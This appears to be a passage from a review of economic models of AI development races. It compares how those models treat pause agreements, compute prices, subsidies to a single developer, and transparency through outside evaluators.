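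Gan assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate during a pause. If capability and compute are complements, freezing capability should weaken the incentive to buy chips, and slower compute growth would help an agreement to pause last longer. In Gan's formula for two equal countries, cheating succeeds once it has produced as much progress as the first 12 months of full-speed development. By that formula, an agreement can last 12.4 months if compute doubles every six months, and about 22 months if it doubles every year.

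### Why the models give different advice

The models differ on the effect of compute prices mainly because they make different assumptions about what produces safety. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, developers use compute to produce safety, so higher compute prices can reduce safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed regardless of the price of compute. In Gan's models, safety knowledge depends on time and on the share of compute devoted to safety, but not on total compute. Scarcer compute would then slow capability research without slowing safety research. If safety research needs large experiments on advanced models, the assumption of Jensen and colleagues is more realistic.

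Market size may also matter. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In its model, giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market exceeds a critical size.

The case for subsidizing one developer depends on why developers want better models. Jensen and colleagues assume that they want to beat rivals, so a developer without serious competition can concentrate on safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, capability is profitable in itself. That model implies that a monopolist would slow down only at a hazard above (1 − g)α, while two rivals could agree to slow down at any hazard above (1 − g)(α − β). The first threshold is higher because a monopolist gets the full benefit of its own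 progress, whereas rivals cancel out part of each other's gains. Complementarity between capability and serving compute makes it more plausible that capability is profitable in itself, which weakens the case for creating a dominant developer.

Advice on transparency depends on whether developers can respond to what they learn. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their precautions only once. If two teams each consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and skill and skimping on safety can affect the result equally, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows how capable anyone is. It rises to 67% when both know everything, because closely matched teams then take more risks. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies can change speed at any time, so information lets them detect and punish cheating.

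Transparency can still backfire when companies can respond. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company that stops can never restart, and it may suspect that its rival will never stop. With faster detection, a company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. When trust is moderate, a small improvement in transparency can therefore prevent both companies from stopping at once, while a larger improvement makes stopping at once possible again.

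If companies published all their research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model of racing companies they would slow down as much as under a common rule. But foreign rivals could use the findings too. Evaluators from other organizations could instead work inside a company and report how capable its unreleased models are without revealing how it built them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests METR for this role. Heavy redactions, like those in METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, would make such reports less useful for building trust between rivals.
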